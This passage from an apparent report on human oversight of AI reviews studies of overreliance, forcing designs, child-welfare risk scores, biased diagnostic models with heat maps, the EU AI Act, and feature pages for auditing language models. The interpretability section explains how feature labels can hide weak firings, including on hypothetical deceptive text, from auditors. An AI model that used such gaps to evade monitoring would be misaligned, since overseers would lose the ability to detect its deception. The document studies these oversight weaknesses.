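- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

The last three are the forcing designs. The analysis covered 199 Mechanical Turk participants, who each worked with two randomly chosen designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. Three of each 12 questions came with wrong advice. The figures below are for choosing the ingredient to remove, and the ratings run from 1 to 5.

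| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust in the suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

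Forcing cut overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI's advice was wrong. But people who had no AI did much better on the same questions, getting 49% right. For the complete answer, which also required the best replacement, forcing raised the share correct from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong, and the fall in overreliance was not significant.

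Accuracy over all questions hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. Estimates from the averages suggest that people chose a different ingredient from a correct AI about 28% of the time when the advice appeared immediately, and about 33% with forcing. If refusing the AI's choice counts as an objection, forcing raises sensitivity (d′) from about 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers the threshold (c) from about 0.5 to 0.2. People became somewhat better at telling bad advice from good, and readier to reject either kind. These estimates are rough. The five-point difference could easily be chance, and people using the on-demand design may sometimes not have looked at the advice they appeared to reject.

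The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any performance measure or rating, so the experiment doesn't show whether designers should make people answer first, wait or ask.

### Liking a design and catching its errors

According to Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the averages in the table support this only weakly. Forcing designs scored slightly lower for preference and trust, but neither difference was significant. People rated these designs as more complex, though they did not find the task more difficult.

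The stronger evidence is a correlation. When the AI was wrong, people performed worse with systems they trusted and preferred more. This may partly reflect differences between people, because someone who trusts AI in general will rate any design highly and also follow the AI's mistakes. Still, a company that chose among these screens by asking users which they liked would probably not choose one that reduced overreliance. A later section describes a similar problem with displays of an agent's log.

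The benefit also varied with how much people enjoy mental effort, which psychologists call "Need for Cognition". Buçinca and colleagues measured this with a short questionnaire and split participants at the median score. Among those who enjoyed effort more, forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57%. Among the others, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Only the first group became significantly better at giving the complete answer when the AI was wrong.

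The researchers conclude that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. When the AI was wrong, both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient to remove, improving from 8% to 29% in one group and from 9% to 26% in the other. Overreliance fell by 20 points in one group and 13 in the other, but each average had a standard error of 5 or 6 points, so the difference between the two reductions may be due to chance.

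People who enjoyed effort had the clearest gains from the forcing designs, yet they trusted and liked them significantly less than the simpler ones. The others rated the two kinds about equally. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a firm might impose stricter steps on users who don't enjoy effort without losing their goodwill, as Buçinca and colleagues suggest.

### Looking at the case before looking at the machine

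Both sets of experiments suggest that it helps people to judge a case before they see the model's answer. When people priced apartments before they saw the model, seeing its weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. One of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs used the same order, and the forcing designs as a group reduced overreliance. A person who has already looked at an apartment's layout, or at the food on a plate, has something to compare with the model's answer.

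This is only suggestive evidence for an answer-first design. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not run an experiment that randomly assigned some people to give their own estimate before seeing the model's and others to give it after. Their third experiment also used a different practice round from the others and did not ask people to guess the model's output. Buçinca and colleagues did assign designs at random, but they had too little data to distinguish the effect of answering first from the effects of waiting for the AI's answer or asking to see it.

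Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also propose hiding a model's weights until someone presses a button to see them, and Buçinca and colleagues tested hiding the advice itself this way. A reviewer examining one apartment loses nothing when the weights are hidden, and an auditor could still open them. But a button only works if reviewers know when to press it, and a person who doesn't suspect a fault has little reason to.

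### Data scientists and explanation charts

The people in these experiments had no training in machine learning. Professionals might be expected to use a detailed display better. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) examined how data scientists use two standard kinds of explanation chart. One came from a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a chart can show exactly what each input contributes. The other came from SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a more complicated model's prediction among its inputs.

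The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They had built in six kinds of problem that data scientists face in practice. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average age, 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at age 38.

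Participants got credit for noticing a problem if they expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more tests when a question touched on it. Even so, they noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Four of the 11 noticed the strange jump at 38, and only one noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under several names. Another participant saw the jump and accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it". Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

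Every group in this study had charts, so it can't show whether the charts made people better or worse at finding the problems. It does show that people's confidence was poorly matched to the number of problems they found.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw correct charts, and the others saw charts with labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw the altered charts had less confidence in the underlying model, but they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable. They were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions, nor significantly less willing to put the model into use. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready for use than not.

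The altered charts misdescribed the model but did not change it, so participants who relied on its good accuracy figures had a sensible reason to approve it. But anyone relying on the charts should have become much more suspicious.

Many participants did not know what the charts measured. Kaur and colleagues asked them to describe the score shown on an axis of each chart. Only 5.6% described it accurately for the chart that explains a single prediction, and 1.9% for each of the other two types. About half misunderstood it completely, and many of the rest repeated the axis title. But participants read values more accurately from the GAM charts than from the SHAP charts, and found the GAM charts less tiring.

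In an exploratory analysis, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But some experienced participants still relied on intuition and accepted the altered charts.

### From online volunteers to working reviewers

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' findings apply to a related task. They showed 796 Mechanical Turk participants explanations from two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, and asked which model would be more accurate. The number of inputs shown had no detectable effect on participants' choices. Showing fewer inputs may make a model easier to imitate without making its quality easier to judge.

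Dinu and colleagues also included a placebo, an explanation made of random numbers. People with the placebo chose correctly 54.8% of the time overall, and 60.2% on a version of the data with more inputs. They may have picked whichever model showed the smaller error on the example, which happened to be the right choice in six of that version's ten examples. People with SHAP explanations chose correctly 69.5% of the time on that version, but only 52.6% on the simpler one. Without the placebo group, someone could have credited SHAP with its whole lead over guessing.

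Working reviewers differ from these volunteers in stakes and expertise. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants a fixed amount for each experiment, from $1.00 to $2.50, regardless of accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues paid $2.50 plus a $3 bonus for the top performer in each batch. Nobody lost money or harmed a patient by accepting a bad answer. Higher stakes may make people check more carefully, or make them more reluctant to contradict a machine. Specialists also know things that volunteers don't, though Kaur and colleagues' results suggest that expertise alone doesn't prevent misreading. The next section covers professionals with real cases, including doctors who read heat maps.

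Professionals also rarely judge a model alone. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, who described interpretation as a joint effort among the people who build, test and use a model. A colleague might point out the three bathrooms that one reviewer missed, but colleagues can also reassure each other. Several participants in Kaur and colleagues' study trusted a tool partly because it was popular.

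All these studies appeared between 2018 and 2021, and none used a language model. Their explanations were weights, percentages and charts. A language model can write a fluent argument for its answer, and Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that training can make such arguments more convincing when the answer is wrong. The apartment and meal experiments don't show whether answering first would help more against a persuasive paragraph than against a chart, or whether people would abandon their own answers more readily.

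Mistakes were far more common in the meal experiment than they are in many working systems. Suppose a 30-second wait reduces overreliance by 16 percentage points, the average for the forcing designs. If a quarter of the suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment, reviewers wait about 12 minutes for each mistake avoided. If only one suggestion in a hundred is wrong, they wait more than five hours. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, based partly on the AI's own uncertainty. Forcing triggered by uncertainty would miss the mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence.

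## Wrong scores and biased advice in child welfare and medicine

A hotline worker who accepts a wrong risk score may leave a child in danger, whereas a volunteer loses nothing by mispricing an apartment. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often did not follow miscalculated risk scores, while hospital clinicians in a trial became less accurate when they saw a biased model's diagnoses. Access to other evidence does not seem enough to explain the difference, because the call workers could look up a family's records and the clinicians also had evidence of their own.

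### A hotline with miscalculated scores

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to Allegheny County's hotline, a call worker decides whether to screen the case in, which sends a social worker to investigate, or screen it out. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that estimates risk from public records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what workers did when a fault made the tool display wrong scores.

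Two statistical models assessed each child in a case. One estimated the probability that the child would later live outside the home, and the other the probability of another call about the child. The tool turned these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest. If any child's score for placement outside the home was 18 or more, the screen also labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". A worker could still screen the case out with a supervisor's approval.

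The screen showed no explanation and none of the inputs. But workers knew what the caller had said, and they could look up hundreds of items in the county's records system on matters such as earlier child welfare cases and criminal history.

Because of the fault, some of the tool's live database queries for those records wrongly returned zero, so the models could treat a family with a long history as having none. Workers who opened the records system still saw the correct history.

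De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Most were the same or close. The analysis covered 11,802 cases from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that included 19 months before the tool's launch. It left out cases in which workers had no choice, such as reports of sexual abuse, which the county must investigate.

A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool produces when it calculates correctly. Even a correct score is only a forecast, and a worker may have good reasons to depart from it, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

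### How far workers departed from wrong scores

The workers did use the tool. They screened in about 45% of cases both before and after its launch, but chose different ones. Among cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

| Cases after the launch | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
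| Displayed score 11–15, all others | around 30% |
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

If workers had followed the score alone, the first two rows would be the same. The results of the investigations also supported the workers' choices. In that score band, social workers provided services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

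Workers corrected scores that were too high much less reliably than scores that were too low. They overrode 43% of mistaken mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels, so most wrongly labelled families still faced an investigation. Below the highest band, workers treated inflated scores much like correct ones. If departing from the displayed score counts as an objection, workers' sensitivity to errors (d′) was about 0.8 for scores of 11 to 15 that were too low, but only a little over 0.2 for mistaken mandatory labels.

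A long family history may give a worker a specific reason to doubt a middling score, while a short history beside a high score might only mean that the records are incomplete. Workers may also fear missing a child in danger more than ordering an unnecessary visit, and they needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

It is also unclear whether workers noticed that scores were wrong. A worker who never looked at the score would still screen in more of the high-risk cases, because the call and the records also indicate risk. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, workers screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that the displayed score made little difference in these cases. That is hard to reconcile with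 the rise from 58% to 71% after the launch. Workers may have corrected a score they distrusted, or they may have decided from the records and given the score little weight.

The recalculation could also make the workers' judgment look better than it was. Some records changed after the call, for example when the county identified a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation produced the new information, the recalculated score partly reflects the worker's decision to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected scores less than the false zeros did.

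### Clinicians and a model that diagnosed age

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge from written cases with chest X-rays whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians worked in 13 US states and each viewed nine cases. Of the clinicians, 226 saw an AI model's diagnoses with heat maps, which are coloured overlays marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. The other 231 saw the diagnoses alone.

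Some of the models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had deliberately biased others, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The results below come from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | about 73% |
| Accurate model, no heat map | 2.9 points higher |
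| Accurate model with heat map | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with heat map | heat maps did not undo the drop |

The biased model led to roughly one extra wrong diagnosis in every nine. The university's account gives no confidence intervals, so the 1.5-point gain that seemed to come from adding heat maps to accurate advice may be due to chance.

The heat maps showed the bias by highlighting bones, whose density indicates a patient's age, instead of lungs. The University of Michigan describes one patient without pneumonia whom some clinicians diagnosed with it even though the heat map highlighted features outside the lungs.

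### How a heat map is made

One common method is Grad-CAM, which *PulmoX-Net* applies to chest X-rays. The network that reads the image passes it through layers of filters. The last of these layers produces a stack of small grids, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. A program then makes the heat map in four steps:

1. It calculates how much a slight increase in each grid cell would raise the network's score for a diagnosis, such as pneumonia. These rates of change are the gradients.
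2. It averages the gradients over each grid to get that grid's weight, w.
3. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets negative totals to zero.
4. It stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

If A_k(i, j) is the value of grid k at position (i, j), the third step is:

heat(i, j) = max(0, sum over k of w_k × A_k(i, j))

Suppose one grid responds to thin bone and has a weight of 0.8, and another responds to cloudy lung tissue and has a weight of 0.1. The bone grid reads 2 over the spine, the lung grid reads 3 over the left lung, and each reads 0 everywhere else. Multiplying each reading by its weight gives a heat of 1.6 over the spine and 0.3 over the left lung. The spine shows up brightest, so an informed reader could suspect that the model is measuring age.

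The sum does not record which patterns contributed to it, so the map shows where the model found its evidence but not what that evidence was. A bright patch over the lung could come from pneumonia or from an irrelevant mark in the same place. Even a model that estimated age from lung tissue would produce a plausible-looking map. The grids are also much coarser than the X-ray, and *PulmoX-Net* warns against reading a heat map as the outline of a diseased area.

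Clinicians rated 100 of that network's heat maps at 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility. But all 100 came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so the ratings can't show whether its heat maps look less plausible when it is wrong.

Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* says the hope behind these displays is that doctors will notice when a model focuses on irrelevant parts of an image. In Jabbour's trial, the irrelevant parts were highlighted, but clinicians still had to conclude that the diagnosis was unreliable. Jabbour says a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Someone who doesn't know that bone density can stand in for age might dismiss the bright bones as a technical quirk.

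Heat maps may add little even when the AI's advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review also reports a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heat maps highly for trust and understandability.

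### Trials with wrong medical advice

Other researchers have tested how much wrong advice harms professionals' judgments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a similar simulation with radiology residents, in which some of the cancer risk estimates were deliberately wrong.

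*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial by researchers in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians with 20 hours of training in using and critically evaluating AI diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional references. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors.

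| Reviewers and what they had to do | Accuracy with sound advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, rating mammograms | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, same task | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists, same task | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Radiology residents, rating breast images | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| Radiology residents, choosing what to do next | 84.0% | 67.3% |
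| Physicians with ChatGPT, diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% (three of six cases) |
| Physicians with ChatGPT, correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% (three of six cases) |

The drop was 16.7 percentage points for the residents' choice of what to do next (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 26.5). The drop in their ratings could be due to chance, since its interval ran from −0.2 to 21.6. Early-stage residents accounted for the decline, while advanced ones held steady.

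In the ChatGPT trial, the adjusted drop was 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) in the reasoning score and 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) in top diagnoses. If these averages cover all six cases and the sound advice did no harm, the loss on the three faulty cases was about twice as large. Consulting ChatGPT was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so.

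Answering first did not fully protect people from the AI's errors either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants diagnosed X-rays before seeing the AI's heat map and verdict, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

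*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports another randomised trial, in which a remedy did better. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the judgments of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than the other half.

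The three models gave physicians a second opinion on each case. But the trial tested the two aids together, so either could have produced the gain. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to spot, since those models did not make them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar material may make the same one, in which case the light would stay green despite the error.

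### Does independent evidence explain the difference?

The results from Allegheny and the clinical trials differ partly because the researchers made different comparisons. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions made with wrong scores to those made with right ones, while Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians' accuracy with a biased model to their accuracy with no AI. Wrong scores may have done harm in Allegheny too, but nobody can reproduce the faulty scores for the months before the launch, so there is no record of how workers would have handled the same cases without them. The clinicians still got about 62% of diagnoses right with the biased model, so they did not follow it blindly either.

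Even so, the call workers' other records probably helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider them a key factor, which is plausible because the tool had misread facts that workers could read correctly. Workers could quickly see from the records that a family had a history, without understanding how the score worked.

But access to other evidence can't be enough on its own. Jabbour's clinicians had the X-ray and a description of the patient, and the physicians in Pakistan had conventional references. Clinicians without AI were wrong about a quarter of the time, so much of that evidence was hard to interpret. People who are unsure of their own reading have some reason to defer to a machine. A record of three earlier investigations, by contrast, needs little interpretation. Independent evidence seems most useful when it is clear enough to contradict the output and the reviewer looks at it.

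Several other differences could explain the results:

- **Experience.** The Allegheny workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well. In the mammogram experiment, experience reduced the harm, but even very experienced radiologists lost almost 37 points.
- **Stakes.** Call workers decided about real children and might have to answer for a mistake. The clinicians judged written cases, so no patient suffered if they were careless. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which accountability reduced automation bias.
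- **The size of the errors.** Many Allegheny scores were only slightly wrong, while researchers in the trials planted errors that were serious enough to matter.
- **The display.** Allegheny's workers saw a bare number. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or might have persuaded workers that they needn't open the original records.
- **Study design.** The clinical trials assigned advice at random. The Allegheny study looked back at a fault that nobody had planned, so the affected cases may have differed in other ways.

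Reviewers need the authority to disagree with a system as well as good records. The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (TechDispatch, 2025) describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Employment advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

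A direct test would give all participants the same wrong scores and randomly assign which of them can open the underlying records. None of these studies did that, so although independent evidence is a sensible safeguard, the size of its effect is unknown.

### What graders wanted from an oversight screen

Independent checking takes work, and people may not enjoy it. Most of the 12 graders in Faas and colleagues' workshops had tried to check every answer, so they formed their own opinion of each one, much as call workers could form their own opinion of each family from the Allegheny records. But when the graders designed their own screens on paper, they tried to stop themselves from checking every answer.

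Two of the four groups included no button for accepting or rejecting individual grades, only one for finishing the whole task. They thought that deciding on every test would draw them back into grading. Another idea was to have the AI re-evaluate a test on request, instead of having the overseer correct grades directly. All four groups wanted to sort or group tests, for example to find students just below the pass mark. They also asked for confidence scores, the AI's grading policy and highlights on the parts of an answer that determined its grade.

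Participants also wanted clear responsibilities, progress bars, reminders to take breaks and contact with other graders. One group proposed a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers, and another wanted a chatbot with a human name and appearance. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may increase bias.

The highlights that graders asked for have the same weakness as heat maps, because a highlighted sentence doesn't show whether the AI understood it. Removing the accept button could free time for difficult cases, but then nobody would form an independent opinion of most grades. As a compromise, people could grade a small random sample without seeing the AI's marks.

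### What European law requires, and Green's objection

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, including through appropriate human-machine interface tools. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to act on.

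These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by their use, such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate. A developer could supply heat maps and a warning about automation bias and appear to have met much of the article. Yet heat maps did not restore the accuracy of Jabbour's clinicians, and the physicians in Pakistan followed planted errors even after 20 hours of training.

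The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch guidance is more specific about practice, though it offers no legal interpretation. If people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, TechDispatch advises organisations to treat the system as though it made the decisions by itself and to provide effective oversight. It calls for interfaces that encourage critical thinking, and for reviewers to have enough time and authority to disagree. It also recommends confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision, but the clinical evidence better supports its warning that coherent explanations can make a flawed model look legitimate.

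Ben Green makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people often cannot provide the oversight such policies demand, and that the policies can therefore legitimise faulty systems. An agency can point to the person who checks the output and avoid asking whether it should use the algorithm at all. Green would require agencies to justify the algorithm first and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. TechDispatch similarly warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its errors.

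The Allegheny case is good evidence against the claim that human oversight is merely symbolic. Workers limited the damage from a fault that nobody had anticipated, and De-Arteaga and colleagues use the case to argue against full automation. But it also supports Green's demand for checks on the system itself. The fault was discovered only some time after the launch, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have found it if the screen had shown the inputs. Workers quietly made better decisions than the score suggested, which gave the county little sign that its database queries were returning zeros.

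## Feature pages built from a language model's strongest examples

Call workers and clinicians judged what a system produced. Researchers who audit a language model also examine its internal activity, partly to catch problems that its answers don't reveal. This activity consists of thousands of numbers for every word, so researchers need a display that makes it readable. They usually use a page about a single feature, a pattern of activity that they try to interpret as standing for something. Most of the page shows the passages on which the feature was most active, and these can be a poor guide to the other text it responds to.

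### From activations to features

Each layer of a language model represents a token, or word fragment, as a list of numbers called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. This can work because only a few concepts matter at any one token.

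A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts the activations into a much longer list that is mostly zeros, then rebuilds the original from that list. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) gives the standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the original list, z is the longer list and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. The W and b terms are weights and constants that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each position in z is one feature, and its value measures how strongly the feature fires.

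Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂. That alone would not make z sparse, so one version adds a penalty for activity:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the values in z)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the rebuilt version less accurate. Another version, called TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest values. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, kept 32 values and used 64 times as many features as the original list had numbers. A list of 1,000 activations would therefore become 64,000 features, of which at most 32 are active on any token.

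Nothing in this objective requires a feature to make sense to a person. Someone still has to work out what each one responds to.

### How researchers build a feature page

Researchers usually build the page in four steps:

1. They run the language model over a large collection of text and record how strongly the feature fires on each token.
2. They sort the tokens by strength and print the top few with the surrounding words.
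3. They draw a histogram, a bar chart of how many tokens fell at each level of strength.
4. They give the top passages to another language model, which writes a short label.

The format spread for practical reasons. Researchers had already learned a lot about image networks by looking at the pictures that most strongly activated a unit. Autoencoders then produced tens of thousands of features. Heap and colleagues note that this is too many to describe by hand, but a language model can label them automatically. A person can also read a label and a few examples quickly.

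In an invented example, a feature fires on 10,000 tokens. The page shows the strongest 20, which all come from legal text, and the automatic label is "legal text".

| Invented example | Tokens | From legal text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 20, printed on the page | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Strongest 100 | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| The other 9,900 | 9,900 | 1,980 | 20% |
| All firings | 10,000 | 2,075 | 21% |

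The label fits about 21% of the firings. The histogram would show that most firings are weak, but not what text they come from. An auditor looking for signs of deception would have no reason to open this page, even if many of the weak firings came from passages where the model was misleading someone.

The label could still be defended if weak firings hardly affect what the model does. That may be true, but there are so many weak firings that someone has to check. Even if the strongest 100 firings were ten times as strong as the others on average, legal text would account for only 27% of the feature's total activity.

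### One neuron in four collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021) found that the choice of text can mislead people even when they read the top examples carefully. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an early language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, other Wikipedia text, and novels.

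In the Quora sentences, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and described events. In the novels, it responded most to people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who had seen only one collection could have confidently given the neuron a label that didn't fit the top sentences from the other two.

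Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection a set came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. For comparison, some sets contained the top examples for a "random direction", which is a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers.

| Sentences in the set | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
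| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions produced patterns as often as real neurons did, so finding a pattern in a neuron's examples is poor evidence that the neuron has a special role.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes for this. First, BERT represents similar sentences with similar numbers, so the sentences furthest along any direction will often resemble one another. Second, BERT places the four collections in different regions, which a simple classifier could tell apart with high accuracy, so the most extreme sentences in a collection of novels are likely to share something typical of novels. The third cause is annotator error.

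They also tracked how often particular words appeared as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily for between 23% and 30% of word-neuron pairs. Only about 6% showed the same trend in both the novels and the question-answering passages. So some trends held across collections, but many were specific to one kind of text.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may escape the illusion for two reasons. The neurons it studies each promote one particular next word, which makes them more likely to behave consistently, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two parts of a varied collection. That variety helps against the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found. But the paper leaves weaker activations to future work, so it doesn't address the problem in the invented example, where the page goes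 wrong because it shows only the strongest activations.

### How accurate are automatic labels?

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues published GPT-4's explanations for about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token in a few passages, then correlating those predictions with the real activations.

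Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 neuron explanations that scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences. They then searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired and checked whether those passages fitted the explanation.

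Neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted their explanations, and only 50% of the text that made a neuron fire fitted its explanation. For example, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Randomly paired explanations and neurons scored zero on the combined measure, so the explanations did carry information. But among these 300, explanations with higher GPT-4 scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

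The original score could miss such errors because it used just ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The score will expose the mistake only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a share n of passages does, the chance is:

1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If "2001" appears in one passage out of a thousand, about one scoring in 200 would reveal the error. The remedy is to look for text that the label covers and check whether the neuron responds to it, as Huang and colleagues did.

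Their test was stricter than the standard Bills and colleagues had set. It counted any activation above zero as a firing, whereas a high GPT-4 score only indicated that the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. Such an explanation may be enough for someone who wants to know what activates a neuron most strongly, but an auditor who has to decide whether a neuron is ever active in a dangerous situation needs the stricter test.

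Labels can also be too vague to test. More than 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether that covers pasta or flour. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better for explanations where precision matters.

### Labels that predict and neurons that matter

A label can describe when a neuron fires without showing that the model uses the neuron for anything. To test whether the model uses a neuron, Huang and colleagues ran interchange interventions, which copy the neuron's value from one run of the model into another. If a neuron carries the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", then replacing its value with the one it had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the model's answer from 2024 to 2001.

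The researchers tried this on tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places, using groups of neurons whose labels mentioned the relevant concept. On most tasks, the groups chosen using GPT-4's labels changed the model's answers about as much as random groups of the same size. Neurons for numbers did better than random, but far worse than neurons the researchers had picked by measuring which ones responded to the right words. The success of those measured neurons shows that the test could be passed. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour in any of the tasks.

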